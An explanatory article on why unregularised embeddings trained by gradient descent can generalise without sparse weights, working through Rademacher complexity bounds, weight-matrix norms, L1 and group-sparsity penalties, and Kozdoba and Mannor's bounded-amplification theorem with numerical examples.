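# Why embeddings trained by gradient descent without regularisation can generalise without being sparse

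## Embedding losses, weight norms and the generalisation gap

An embedding is a map that turns an input, such as a photograph or an email, into a list of numbers (the map's outputs), so that similar inputs land close together and dissimilar inputs land far apart. Computers learn these maps from examples, and a learned map is useful only if it also works on inputs outside the training data. A common explanation of why it does is sparsity: the map may have a great many weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), but if only a few of them are large, it has little room to fit the accidents of the training data. In *Dimension Free Generalization Bounds for Non Linear Metric Learning* (2021; published at ICLR 2022 as *Two Regimes of Generalization for Non-Linear Metric Learning*), Kozdoba and Mannor trained embeddings on images of handwritten digits, varying the number of outputs from 1 to 5,000.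 Each extra output added 784 weights. They did not penalise large weights, and the weights did not come out sparse, yet the gap between the loss on the training images and the loss on new ones did not grow with the number of outputs. Some other property of the trained weights has to account for this, and it is not obvious which one, or why ordinary training should produce it.

### Learning a distance from labelled pairs

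Researchers call this kind of problem metric learning. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (Bellet, Habrard and Sebban, 2013) dates its rise to 2002, when Xing and colleagues cast it as a convex optimisation problem. In its basic form, the training data are pairs of inputs marked as similar ("must-link") or dissimilar ("cannot-link"), and an algorithm searches for the distance that agrees best with these marks. A simpler method then uses the learned distance, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the training inputs closest to it.

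Face identification shows why a learned distance is useful. Two photographs of one person in different light can differ in almost every pixel, while photographs of two people in the same pose and light can be close pixel by pixel. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a deep network on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people to map each image to 128 numbers. They judged two photographs to show the same person if the squared distance between their outputs was below a threshold. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, a threshold of about 1.24 classified 99.63% of pairs correctly.

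Schroff and colleagues also tested their network with 64, 128, 256 and 512 outputs. It accepted between 85.6% and 87.9% of same-person pairs when set to wrongly accept one different-person pair in a thousand, and the differences were within the noise. This is weak evidence that extra outputs do little harm, because the last layer held only about half a million of the network's 140 million parameters.

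FaceNet learned from triplets (a photograph, a matching one and a non-matching one), but the theory in this area mostly uses pairs. The training set consists of n labelled pairs ((x, x′), y), where x and x′ are vectors of d features. The label y is 1 if the two inputs belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. The pairs are independent, but the two inputs within a pair may depend on each other. Such pairs can be built from any classification dataset by checking whether two inputs have the same label.

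The simplest embedding that is not just a linear map has one layer:

f(x) = φ(Aᵀx)

Here A is a d × k matrix of weights, with one column for each output. To compute output j, each feature of x is multiplied by its weight in column j, and the products are added up. A fixed function φ, from numbers to numbers, is then applied to the sum. Kozdoba and Mannor used either the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, or φ(x) = x, which gives a linear embedding. The theory mainly requires φ to be Lipschitz, meaning that its value never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

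The distance function is the squared Euclidean distance between two embedded inputs, divided by the number of outputs:

ρ(x, x′) = (1/k) · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

ρ is called a metric, though it isn't strictly one, because squared distances can break the triangle inequality. Dividing by k makes ρ an average over the outputs, so each output can be treated as an estimate of how far apart the two inputs are. If every column of A has length at most a, every input has length at most b, and φ has Lipschitz constant 1, then ρ lies between 0 and 4a²b² however many outputs there are. Without the division, ρ would generally grow as outputs were added, and a threshold that suited 10 outputs would be useless for 5,000. Dividing by something that grows faster than k would shrink all distances towards zero as k grew, making any guarantee about them trivial. Kozdoba and Mannor point out that dividing by k does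 not by itself explain why wide embeddings generalise. The values of ρ stay in a fixed range, but the set of distance functions one can build keeps growing with k, so a limit on the gap that ignores k still needs a proof.

What remains is a loss, a number that is high when ρ disagrees with the label. A typical one uses two thresholds, S and D, and a slope λ:

- for a same-class pair (y = 1): loss = min(1, λ · max(0, ρ − S))
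- for a different-class pair (y = 0): loss = min(1, λ · max(0, D − ρ))

A same-class pair has zero loss when its distance is at most S, and a different-class pair has zero loss when its distance is at least D. With S = 0.1, D = 0.5 and λ = 2, two images of the same digit at distance 0.25 have a loss of 0.3, while two images of different digits at that distance have a loss of 0.5. Capping each pair's loss at 1 prevents one badly placed pair from dominating the average.

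Stochastic gradient descent is the usual way to reduce this loss. Each step takes a fresh batch of pairs, finds the direction in which changing A raises the batch's average loss fastest, and moves A slightly the opposite way. Kozdoba and Mannor typically paired each of 500 inputs with each of another 500, giving 250,000 pairs per batch. On the digit images their loss was unregularised, meaning that it had no penalty on the weights. Many metric-learning methods add such a penalty, and Bellet and colleagues write the general objective as a loss plus a multiple of some regulariser.

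The training loss differed slightly from the loss in the theory. It had no cap, S was 0, D was 0.5 for the digits, and same-class pairs counted nine times as much as the others, because with ten classes only about one random pair in ten is a same-class pair. The pairs in a batch were also not independent, since each input appeared in 500 of them. The theorems still hold, because they apply to every embedding in a given class of embeddings, regardless of how it was found. But they bound the generalisation gap for the capped loss on independent pairs, and the experiments measured a similar but not identical gap.

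### The gap and the inequality that bounds it

Let R denote the expected loss of an embedding, which is its average loss over all the pairs the data source could produce, and let R̂ denote its average loss on the n training pairs. The generalisation gap is R − R̂. Nobody can compute R exactly, so experimenters estimate it on test data not used in training.

An embedding can have a small generalisation gap and still have a high loss. If every weight is zero, all inputs map to the same point. Same-class pairs then have zero loss, every different-class pair has the same fixed loss, and the average loss is about equal on training and test data. The gap is close to zero, but the embedding is useless. Schroff and colleagues found that a network could collapse to f(x) = 0 early in training if they always chose the hardest non-matching faces. A guarantee that the gap is small therefore implies a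 low loss on new data only when the training loss is also low.

For a single embedding chosen before seeing the data, the gap is easy to control, since R̂ is then an ordinary sample average whose expected value is R. This argument fails for a trained embedding, because gradient descent selects it for doing well on the training pairs, and among very many candidates some will do well by luck. A uniform bound avoids the problem by limiting the gap for every embedding in a stated class at once, including whichever one training produces.

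How large that limit must be depends on how flexible the class is, and Rademacher complexity is a way to measure the flexibility. Let F be the set of distance functions ρ that the embeddings in the class produce. Attach to each training pair a random sign ε, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Look for the function in F whose distances line up best with the signs, large where the sign is + and small where it is −. Average the best score over all the ways the signs could fall:

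ℜₙ(F) = (1/n) · E [ max over ρ in F of Σᵢ εᵢ ρ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) ]

Suppose there are two training pairs and F holds two functions, one giving the distances (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). For the signs (+, +), (+, −) and (−, +), the better function scores 1. For (−, −), both score −1. The average is 0.5, and dividing by n = 2 gives a complexity of 0.25. With only one function in F, the scores would average to 0, and so the complexity would be 0. Adding functions that give (1, 1) and (0, 0) to the original two raises the complexity to 0.5. Sutherland's (2025) lecture notes, *Rademacher Complexity*, give the two extremes, which are 0 for any single function and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1. Such a class can fit pure noise, so a good fit to the training data is no evidence that the fitted function will generalise.

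The inequality that connects the two ideas holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training pairs, for every embedding in the class:

R − R̂ ≤ 2 · L · ℜₙ(F) + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the most the loss can change per unit change in ρ. For the loss above, L = λ. Each part of the right-hand side comes from one step of the proof, and Sutherland goes through them in order.

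The factor 2 comes from comparing the real sample with an imaginary second sample of n pairs. The expected loss equals the expected value of the average loss on the second sample, so the worst gap is, on average, no larger than the worst difference between the average losses on the two samples. The i-th pairs of the two samples have the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the expected worst difference, and the difference between their losses can be given a random sign. The signed sum then splits into two sums, one per sample, and each contributes one Rademacher complexity.

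L appears because the argument so far concerns the complexity of the losses, while F contains distances. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, passing a set of values through functions of slope at most L multiplies its complexity by at most L. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a steep loss function, which turns small differences in distance into large differences in loss.

The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one training pair can change the worst gap by at most 1/n, and a quantity that depends so little on any one pair is usually close to its average. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.01, the term is about 0.015. It doesn't depend on d or k, so if the bound is worse for wide embeddings, the increase must come from ℜₙ(F).

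The complexity can be averaged over all possible samples or computed on the actual training sample. In *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a chapter of their machine learning textbook, Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar give a different confidence term for each. The term above is for the averaged version. The version for the actual sample needs 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), or about 0.049 in the same example. Kozdoba and Mannor define the complexity on the training sample but use the smaller term. This doesn't invalidate their result, because their bounds on the complexity hold for every sample of inputs of bounded length, and so for the average as well.

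Such an inequality only gives an upper limit, so a large value is not evidence of a large gap. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, note that bounds of this type are typically conservative and miss the trends that experiments show. The trend matters for the puzzle about wide embeddings, because a bound that grows with k when evaluated at the trained weights cannot explain a gap that stays constant, even if the bound is formally correct.

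### Three ways to measure a weight matrix

Bounds on ℜₙ(F) depend on the size of A, and there are several reasonable notions of size. The (2,1)-norm is the sum of the lengths of the columns. The (2,∞)-norm is the length of the longest column. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. (A and Aᵀ have the same spectral norm, so it also limits how far Aᵀ can stretch an input.)

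Let d = 2 and k = 3, and let A have rows (3, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 0). Its columns are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 0), with lengths 3, 2 and 4, so the (2,1)-norm is 9 and the (2,∞)-norm is 4. The spectral norm is the greatest output length over inputs of length 1. The input (1, 0) gives (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, and (0, 1) gives (0, 2, 0), which has length 2. Other inputs of length 1 give lengths between these, so the spectral norm is 5. It exceeds the length of the longest column because the first and third columns point the same way, and an input in that direction produces a nonzero output from both.

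Duplicating every column of A widens the embedding to six columns without changing what it does.

| Norm | A (2 × 3) | A with every column written twice (2 × 6) |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1)-norm | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 18 |
| (2,∞)-norm | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral norm | 5 | 5√2 ≈ 7.07 |

The distance function is the same in both cases. With φ(x) = x, for example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0) are at distance 25/3 under the first matrix and 50/6 under the second. The second matrix has twice the (2,1)-norm of the first and √2 times the spectral norm, but the same (2,∞)-norm. Copying columns is an artificial way to widen an embedding, but the norms of the embeddings that Kozdoba and Mannor trained on digits scale with k in the same way.

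### Three things people call sparse

In one sense, a matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, because training resets all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero after every step. The matrix A above is mildly sparse in this sense, since three of its six entries are zero.

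None of its columns is zero, however, so it is not sparse in the sense that matters for bounds on embeddings, which is that only a few columns are long. A matrix with 100 columns, each holding a single entry equal to 1, consists almost entirely of zeros if d is large, but its (2,1)-norm is 100. If a matrix instead has one long, filled column and 99 columns of zeros, its (2,1)-norm is the length of the filled column. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, classifies the removal of a whole row or column as structured sparsity, as opposed to the removal of scattered entries. When Kozdoba and Mannor write that unregularised training does not give sparse solutions, they mean sparsity in columns. The short columns need not be exactly zero, as long as they add little to the (2,1)-norm.

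The word "sparse" also describes outputs when only a few are active, meaning nonzero, for a given input. Which outputs are active depends on the input as well as on the weights. With φ(x) = x, the input (1, 0) activates two of the three outputs of A and (0, 1) activates one. Deleting a column makes its output zero for every input, so the column sense and the output sense partly overlap. They differ because some methods compute all the outputs with the full set of weights and only then discard some of them, as *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"* (2023) points out. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) reports that few outputs can be active even in transformers trained with no explicit regularisation, and traces this to a drift of the weights towards negative values during training. This is not evidence that unregularised training makes columns short.

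From here on, "sparse" without further qualification means few long columns.

### What "dimension-free" means

A bound is dimension-free if the number of features d and the number of outputs k appear in it only inside logarithms or through norms. The simplest example, which has no embedding, is the class of linear functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, on n inputs of length at most C. To match a set of random signs as well as possible, w should point along the signed sum of the inputs. The signs make the inputs partly cancel, so this sum typically has length at most C√n, whereas it could reach Cn if the signed inputs all pointed the same way. Multiplying by B and dividing by n bounds the complexity by BC/√n, which does not depend on d. Sutherland compares this with an older argument for the same class, which counts the functions needed to approximate all the others and gives an extra factor of √(d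 log n). So a bound may contain a dimension only because of how it was proved, even if the behaviour of the class does not depend on it.

A "dimension-free" bound can still grow with the dimension d, because the norms in it can. An input with d features, each about 1 in size, has length √d, so a bound proportional to the squared length of the inputs, as the bounds for embeddings are, grows in proportion to d. Kozdoba and Mannor avoided this with their second dataset, newsgroup emails with d = 15,000 word counts each, by scaling every email to length 1. A dimension-free bound can also be too large to be useful. If the loss is between 0 and 1, a bound of 3 is true but gives no information.

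*Sample Complexity of Learning Mahalanobis Distance Metrics* (Verma and Branson, 2015) proves matching upper and lower bounds for linear metric learning, which show that the number of examples needed still grows with the dimension of the representation when nothing is assumed about the distribution of the data. This is consistent with a dimension-free bound that caps the norms, because on some data no embedding within the cap will fit. Without a cap, however, overfitting is a danger. The newsgroup emails had about 7,700 training examples and 15,000 features, so even an embedding with a single output could overfit badly if its one column were free to grow. For this dataset, Kozdoba and Mannor did add a penalty on the length of the longest column.

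## How L1-type penalties produce sparse embeddings and a guarantee

The standard way to get a matrix with only a few long columns is to add a penalty on the weights to the training loss. A penalty on the squared weights shrinks all of them but makes almost none of them zero, whereas an L1 penalty, which sums their absolute values, sets many of them to exactly zero.

### Soft-thresholding

Suppose that the loss, as a function of one weight w, is ½(w − v)², so that training without a penalty gives w = v. An L1 penalty μ|w|, where μ is its strength, moves the minimum to

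w = sign(v) · max(|v| − μ, 0)

This operation is soft-thresholding: it moves v towards zero by μ and stops if it gets there. With the squared penalty (μ/2)w², the minimum is at w = v/(1 + μ), so every weight shrinks by the same proportion. For μ = 0.5:

| v (no penalty) | L1 penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.07 |

The L1 and squared penalties have different effects because their slopes differ near zero. Moving w slightly away from 0 in the direction of v lowers the loss at a rate of |v| and raises the L1 penalty at a rate of μ, so if |v| is below μ, the move increases the total and w stays at 0. The squared penalty has a slope of μw, which is zero at w = 0, so any nonzero v gives a nonzero w.

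### Why ordinary gradient steps miss zero

The table gives the exact minimum, but stochastic gradient descent doesn't compute exact minima. It moves in steps, and the L1 penalty's part of each step does not shrink as the weight approaches zero. With step size η, the penalty moves the weight toward zero by ημ each time, so the weight eventually crosses zero and the next step moves it back.

In *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024), Kumar worked through the simplest case, a loss consisting of the penalty alone. With η = 0.01, μ = 1 and a starting weight of 0.5053, the weight reaches 0.0053 after fifty steps, then alternates between −0.0047 and 0.0053 indefinitely. Kumar proved that if the starting weights are random, they are all nonzero at every step with probability 1, since a weight reaches zero only if its starting value is an exact multiple of ημ. A stronger penalty leaves a larger weight.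 With μ = 100, the weight alternates between 0.5053 and −0.4947. Reducing η narrows the oscillation but does not eliminate it.

The effect also appears in real networks. Kumar continued training VGG16, an image classifier, with an L1 penalty and a step size of 0.003. With μ = 2, plain gradient descent left fewer than 0.2% of the weights within 0.00001 of zero. With a penalty at least a thousand times weaker, it left more than 90% of them there. The distance the penalty moves a weight in each step explains much of the difference. At μ = 2 this distance is 0.006, 600 times the 0.00001 cut-off, while under the weaker penalty it is less than the cut-off.

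A proximal step avoids the overshoot. The algorithm takes a gradient step on the loss without the penalty, then soft-thresholds the result by ημ. This solves the one-weight problem above exactly, with v equal to the weight after the gradient step. In Kumar's example, the weight goes from 0.0053 to max(0.0053 − 0.01, 0) = 0 and stays there. With a real loss, the weight stays at zero as long as the slope of the loss there is no steeper than μ, though a noisy batch can push it off for a while.

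For a least-squares loss, this procedure is the Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm (ISTA), which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives as a special case of proximal gradient descent. *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the ℓ1 Regularization* (2024) describes a version for neural networks that applies the proximal step to the weights after every batch and ordinary gradient descent to the biases (the constants a layer adds to its sums). Kumar objects that in a general network soft-thresholding produces zeros but does not minimise the penalised loss, because the theory behind it assumes a smooth loss. That seems right, but it matters less for generalisation, because a uniform bound does not require the embedding to minimise the penalised loss.

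### Removing whole columns

An L1 penalty on the entries of A can set entries throughout the matrix to zero and still leave every column nonzero. The (2,1) penalty is μ times the sum of the columns' Euclidean norms, and it acts on each column as the L1 penalty acts on a single weight. Its proximal step reduces each column's norm by ημ without changing the column's direction, or sets the column to zero if its norm is less than ημ.

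The matrix from the previous section has columns (3, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 0). A threshold of 2.5 reduces their lengths from 3, 2 and 4 to 0.5, 0 and 1.5, so the second output disappears. In a column that survives, nonzero entries shrink but stay nonzero. For example, a threshold of 0.5 turns the column (3, 0.1) into about (2.5, 0.08), whereas entrywise soft-thresholding would give (2.5, 0).

The (2,1) penalty also favours putting the same distance function into fewer columns. Suppose φ(x) = x and four columns of A are identical, each of length 1. Replacing them with one column of length 2 in the same direction and three columns of zeros changes no distance, because the squared outputs add up to the same total. The sum of squared lengths stays at 4, so a squared penalty is the same for both matrices, but the (2,1)-norm falls from 4 to 2.

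Ordinary gradient steps overshoot here too. *Group and Exclusive Sparse Regularization-based Continual Learning of CNNs* (2026) applies the proximal remedy to groups of weights, alternating an epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary training with a proximal step on the filters of an image network. A guarantee doesn't require exact zeros, however. A column that the penalty would remove hovers at a length below ημ, so all such columns together add at most kημ to the (2,1)-norm. This is negligible if the steps are small, but could reach 50 with k = 5,000 outputs and ημ = 0.01.

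*Learning Contrastive Embedding in Low-Dimensional Space* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of penalty to contrastive learning, in which an encoder network learns from unlabelled data by pulling together its outputs for two altered copies of one image and pushing apart its outputs for different images. Chen and colleagues placed an extra matrix L after the encoder, which often has 2,048 outputs or more, and added two terms to the loss. The first is a reconstruction error, which is small if multiplying the output of L by Lᵀ recovers the encoder's output. The second is a penalty on L, either its (2,1)-norm or its nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. Penalising it drives the matrix towards low rank, so its outputs lie in a space of few dimensions.

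They compared this with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on the image dataset STL-10. After 400 epochs, SimCLR reached 76.2% accuracy with 2,048 outputs and 74.2% with 256. With 256 outputs and a penalty, accuracy was 79.3% for the (2,1)-norm and 79.2% for the nuclear norm. With the reconstruction term but no penalty on L, it was 74.1%, so the gain came from the penalty. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, the best SimCLR result was 90.3%, and the penalised versions with 256 outputs reached 92.3% and 93.1%. After only 100 epochs there was no reliable difference. On ImageNet-100, a larger dataset, the nuclear-norm penalty raised the accuracy of another contrastive method, CMC, from 73.58% to 76.91%.

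These gains are in accuracy, and Chen and colleagues did not measure the generalisation gap. They also trained with ordinary gradient steps, so the unwanted columns of L would get close to zero without reaching it. Since L multiplies the encoder's output from the left, a zero column of L discards one of the encoder's features, not one of the final outputs. Newer work has mostly moved from sparse columns to sparse outputs. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) trains sparse codes with a contrastive loss, and *PUMA* (2026) trains a sparse encoder on top of a frozen embedding model, keeping only the largest outputs for each input.

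### Guarantees for linear metrics

A penalty can also lead to a guarantee, as *Generalisation Bounds for Metric and Similarity Learning* (Cao, Guo and Ying, 2012) shows for linear metrics. The distance between inputs x and x′ is (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), where M is a symmetric d × d matrix. A linear embedding with weights A is the case M = AAᵀ/k. Training forms every pair from n labelled inputs and minimises the average loss over pairs plus μ‖M‖², where the norm can be any of several. A pair's loss is zero if its distance is on the correct side of a learned threshold by a margin of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

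If M and the threshold are both zero, every pair has a loss of 1 and the penalty is zero. The minimum of the objective is therefore at most 1, so the solution must satisfy μ‖M‖² ≤ 1, or ‖M‖ ≤ 1/√μ. The penalty thus confines the solution to a class that doesn't depend on the data, as a uniform bound requires.

What remains is to find how well matrices of norm at most 1 can match random signs. For a linear metric, the signed sum of the distances is linear in M. One multiplies each entry of M by the matching entry of

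G = Σᵢ εᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xᵢ − xᵢ′)ᵀ

and adds up the products. Each entry of G is a sum of numbers with random signs, and its typical size is of order √n if the features lie between 0 and 1. Now the choice of norm makes a large difference. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and under a cap on it the best M spreads its weight over all d² entries of G, which gives a score of about d√n. Under an L1 cap, the best M puts everything on the single largest entry of G. The largest of d² such sums is only about √(log d) times the typical one. Under a (2,1) cap the best M uses one row of d entries, and the result falls in between.

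For inputs in [0, 1]^d, Cao and colleagues obtained these bounds on the complexity term, which the last column evaluates at d = 1,000 and n = 100,000:

| Norm of M | Bound on the complexity term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 2d/√n | 6.3 |
| (2,1) | 4√(e · d · log d)/√n | 1.7 |
| L1 | 4√(e · log d)/√n | 0.055 |

The bound on the gap is 4/√μ times this term, plus further terms of order 1/√n. Cao and colleagues conclude that L1 penalties have a clear advantage when d is large.

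That holds when a sparse M fits the data. The table compares matrices with equal norms, but if M has m nonzero entries of equal size, its L1 norm is √m times its Frobenius norm. Per unit of norm, the L1 bound in the table is about 115 times smaller than the Frobenius bound, so it gives the better guarantee when m is below roughly 13,000 out of a million entries. If M has no zeros, √m is 1,000 and the L1 bound is nearly nine times larger than the Frobenius bound.

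The (2,1)-norm in this table also differs from the one that measures the columns of an embedding, because it acts on M, whose rows and columns both correspond to input features. A zero row of M means that the distance ignores a feature, but it doesn't show how many outputs the embedding uses. For example, if A has a single column of ones and is otherwise zero, the embedding uses only one output, yet M has no zero entries. If A is the identity matrix, M is diagonal, so almost all its entries are zero, but all the columns of A have the same length.

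### The sparse bound for non-linear embeddings

A non-linear φ breaks the argument above, because the distance is no longer linear in M. The Frobenius-norm bound of Verma and Branson fails for non-linear embeddings too. Kozdoba and Mannor proved a replacement, their Theorem 1. Consider every matrix A whose (2,1)-norm is at most t and whose spectral norm is at most s, and let b be the length of the largest input and 1 the Lipschitz constant of φ. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

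ℜₙ(F) ≤ 1/n + b² · s · t / (k√n)

The theorem requires φ(0) = 0. The sigmoid has φ(0) = ½, but we can subtract ½ from every output without changing any distance. Capping the (2,1)-norm is enough to make the bound finite, because the spectral norm is never larger than the (2,1)-norm.

The proof replaces the infinite class of embeddings with finite lists. Each embedding A produces a vector of n distances, one per training pair. A cover of radius r is a list of vectors such that every vector the class can produce is within r of one on the list. The complexity of a finite list grows only with the square root of the logarithm of its length, so it remains to show that short lists can cover the class.

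**Covering the weighted sums.** Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the first inputs of the pairs. Then XA contains the sums that the embedding computes before applying φ. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, showed in their work on classifiers that some list covers all the matrices XA with

log(length of list) ≤ (t²b²n / r²) · log(2dk)

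The proof uses Maurey's sparsification lemma, which relies on random sampling. XA is a weighted combination of 2dk building blocks, one for each choice of feature, output and sign. Each block is the feature's column of X, rescaled to length 1, given the chosen sign and placed in the column for the chosen output. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights add up to at most t · b√n. Suppose we draw m blocks at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and take their average, scaled by the total weight. This average differs from XA by about tb√n/√m, so m = t²b²n/r² blocks bring it within r. Some sample of m blocks must do at least as well as a typical one, and there are at most (2dk)^m possible samples, which bounds the length of the list.

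The dimensions end up inside a logarithm because they affect only the number of blocks to choose from, not the number of draws. With d = 784, raising k from 1 to 5,000 increases log(2dk) from 7.4 to 15.9. The (2,1)-norm is essential here because capping the Frobenius norm of A instead would add a factor of k to the lemma.

**From sums to distances.** The second inputs of the pairs need a list of their own, and combining the two lists only doubles the logarithm. Applying φ cannot move two points further apart, because its Lipschitz constant is 1. The squared distance is more awkward, since its slope increases with the size of the outputs. This is where the spectral norm comes in: it keeps every embedded input to a length of at most sb. Within that range, Kozdoba and Mannor show, moving the two embedded inputs by a total of h changes ρ by at most 8sbh/k. A cover of radius r for the sums therefore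 becomes a cover of radius about sbr/k for the distances. In terms of the new radius,

log(length of list) ≤ constant · (s²t²b⁴n / (k²r²)) · log(2dk)

The slope limit holds only for matrices in the class, but the sampled matrices may lie outside it. Kozdoba and Mannor therefore replace each sampled matrix with a nearby member of the class, which at most doubles the radius.

A cover at a single radius would give a poor bound, because a coarse list is inaccurate and a fine one is long. Dudley's entropy integral combines all the radii. It bounds the complexity by 4r₀/√n plus 12/n times the integral of √log(length of list) from a smallest radius r₀ up to half the diameter of the class. Here the square root is proportional to 1/r, so the integral is a logarithm multiplied by stb²√n/k. Dividing by n turns this factor into b²st/(k√n). Choosing r₀ = 1/√n gives the 1/n term.

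### What happens when all the columns are long

Suppose that all k columns of A have length a. The (2,1)-norm is then t = ka. The spectral norm can be as large as √k · a, which happens when all the columns point in the same direction. Substituting these values gives

b² · (√k · a) · (ka) / (k√n) = a²b²√k / √n

Dividing by k cancels the growth of the (2,1)-norm but not the growth of the spectral norm. Going from 1 output to 5,000 therefore multiplies the bound by about 71, ignoring logarithmic factors.

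The bound is smaller when the columns point in different directions. If k is at most d and the columns are perpendicular, the spectral norm is a, and the bound doesn't grow with k. But no more than d columns can be perpendicular, and for larger k the spectral norm is at least a√(k/d). For the digit images, with d = 784 and k = 5,000, perfectly spread columns would raise the bound by a factor of only 2.5. The embeddings that Kozdoba and Mannor trained were far from this ideal, as their spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to √k.

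The same substitution shows how sparsity improves the bound. Suppose only m columns are long and the others are zero. Because ρ divides by k, the long columns need length a√(k/m) to keep distances on the same scale as k grows. The (2,1)-norm is then a√(km), the spectral norm is at most a√k, and the bound becomes a²b²√m/√n. Apart from logarithms, the bound now depends only on the number of long columns, so an embedding with 5,000 outputs of which 10 are in use gets the same guarantee as one with 10 outputs.

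With no penalty to shorten columns, m equals k and the factor √k returns, even though the measured gap on the digits stayed flat. The class with long columns might be that flexible, or the factor might come from the proof. There is some reason to suspect the proof, because it uses only how fast ρ can change and ignores that ρ is an average over the outputs.

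## A guarantee that needs bounded columns but no sparsity

The factor √k does come from the proof. Kozdoba and Mannor remove it in their Theorem 4, which uses the fact that ρ is an average. The theorem covers every matrix A whose columns have length at most a, with inputs of length at most b. Write L for the Lipschitz constant of φ, which was 1 in the previous section (the slope of the loss is still λ). Then, up to constants and logarithms,

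ℜₙ(F) ≤ 1/n + a²b²L² / √n

The bound does not include the number of outputs k, and the only norm of A it includes is the (2,∞)-norm, the length of the longest column. All 5,000 columns of a wide embedding may be long. Kozdoba and Mannor call this the bounded-amplification regime and give two proofs.

### One output is as flexible as five thousand

A single column w produces the one-column distance

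h(x, x′) = (φ(w·x) − φ(w·x′))²

and the ρ of an embedding with k outputs is the average of k of these, one for each column of A. Fix a pattern of random signs and look for the matrix whose distances match it best. The score of a matrix is the average of the scores of its columns. The cap on length applies to each column separately, so the best choice for one column does not depend on the choices for the others, and it is the same for all of them. The best matrix therefore repeats the best single column k times, and it scores exactly what that column scores alone:

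max over A of Σᵢ εᵢ ρ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) = max over w of Σᵢ εᵢ h(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

After averaging over the signs, ℜₙ(F) is the same for k outputs as for one. This is a case of a general rule that the complexity of a sum of classes of functions is at most the sum of their complexities. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) states this among several rules for building up such classes.

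The example with two training pairs from the first section illustrates the rule. Suppose only two columns are available, giving the distances (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a complexity of 0.25. An embedding with two outputs can use one of each and produce (0.5, 0.5). This scores 1 for the signs (+, +) and −1 for (−, −), as the original two do. For mixed signs it scores 0, while the better of the original two scores 1. The complexity stays at 0.25 because the new function never scores higher than the better of the original two.

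The complexity of the losses can rise even when the complexity of the distances does not. Suppose both pairs are same-class pairs, with threshold S = 0.5 and slope λ = 2. The original functions have losses (1, 0) and (0, 1). A function with distances (0.5, 0.5) has losses (0, 0), which match the signs (−, −) better than either. Adding it raises the complexity of the losses from 0.25 to 0.375. The contraction lemma keeps this complexity below λ times the complexity of the distances, here 0.5, at any width. So the theorem bounds the generalisation gap independently of k, but the gap can still vary below that bound.

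What remains is the complexity of one column. Kozdoba and Mannor take this from Theorem 1, their bound for the sparse regime, with k = 1. The (2,1)-norm and the spectral norm of a single column both equal its length, so the factor st/k becomes a². For φ(x) = x, two rules from the first section give the same result with an explicit constant. The difference x − x′ has length at most 2b, so the linear functions w·(x − x′) have complexity at most 2ab/√n. Their values lie between −2ab and 2ab, where the square has slope at most 4ab, so squaring them gives

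ℜₙ(F) ≤ 8a²b² / √n

This version has no logarithms, so it does not depend on d. Bartlett and Mendelson's rule for functions of several arguments also gives a bound independent of d for a non-linear φ, with a larger constant.

With a = b = 1 and 10,000 pairs, the linear bound is 0.08. For a loss with λ = 2, the guarantee on the gap is then 2 · 2 · 0.08 plus the confidence term of 0.015, or about 0.34. That is weak for a loss between 0 and 1, but a million pairs bring it down to 0.034. Without assumptions on the data, the linear bound cannot be improved, except possibly in its constant. For example, suppose all n pairs are copies of one pair whose inputs lie 2b apart. The best column points along the difference between the two inputs when the signs have a positive sum, and is zero otherwise, so the complexity is about 1.6a²b²/√n.

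Averaging removes k from the bound, whatever columns are permitted, and the cap on column length removes d. Without the cap, if φ is the sigmoid, a very long column gives an output close to 0 or 1, depending on which side of a plane the input lies. Bartlett and Mendelson's results for yes-or-no functions then lead to a complexity of order √(d/n), still without k. For the digit images and 10,000 pairs, √(d/n) is 0.28. For the newsgroup emails, which have more features than training examples, it exceeds 1, so some limit on the columns is necessary there.

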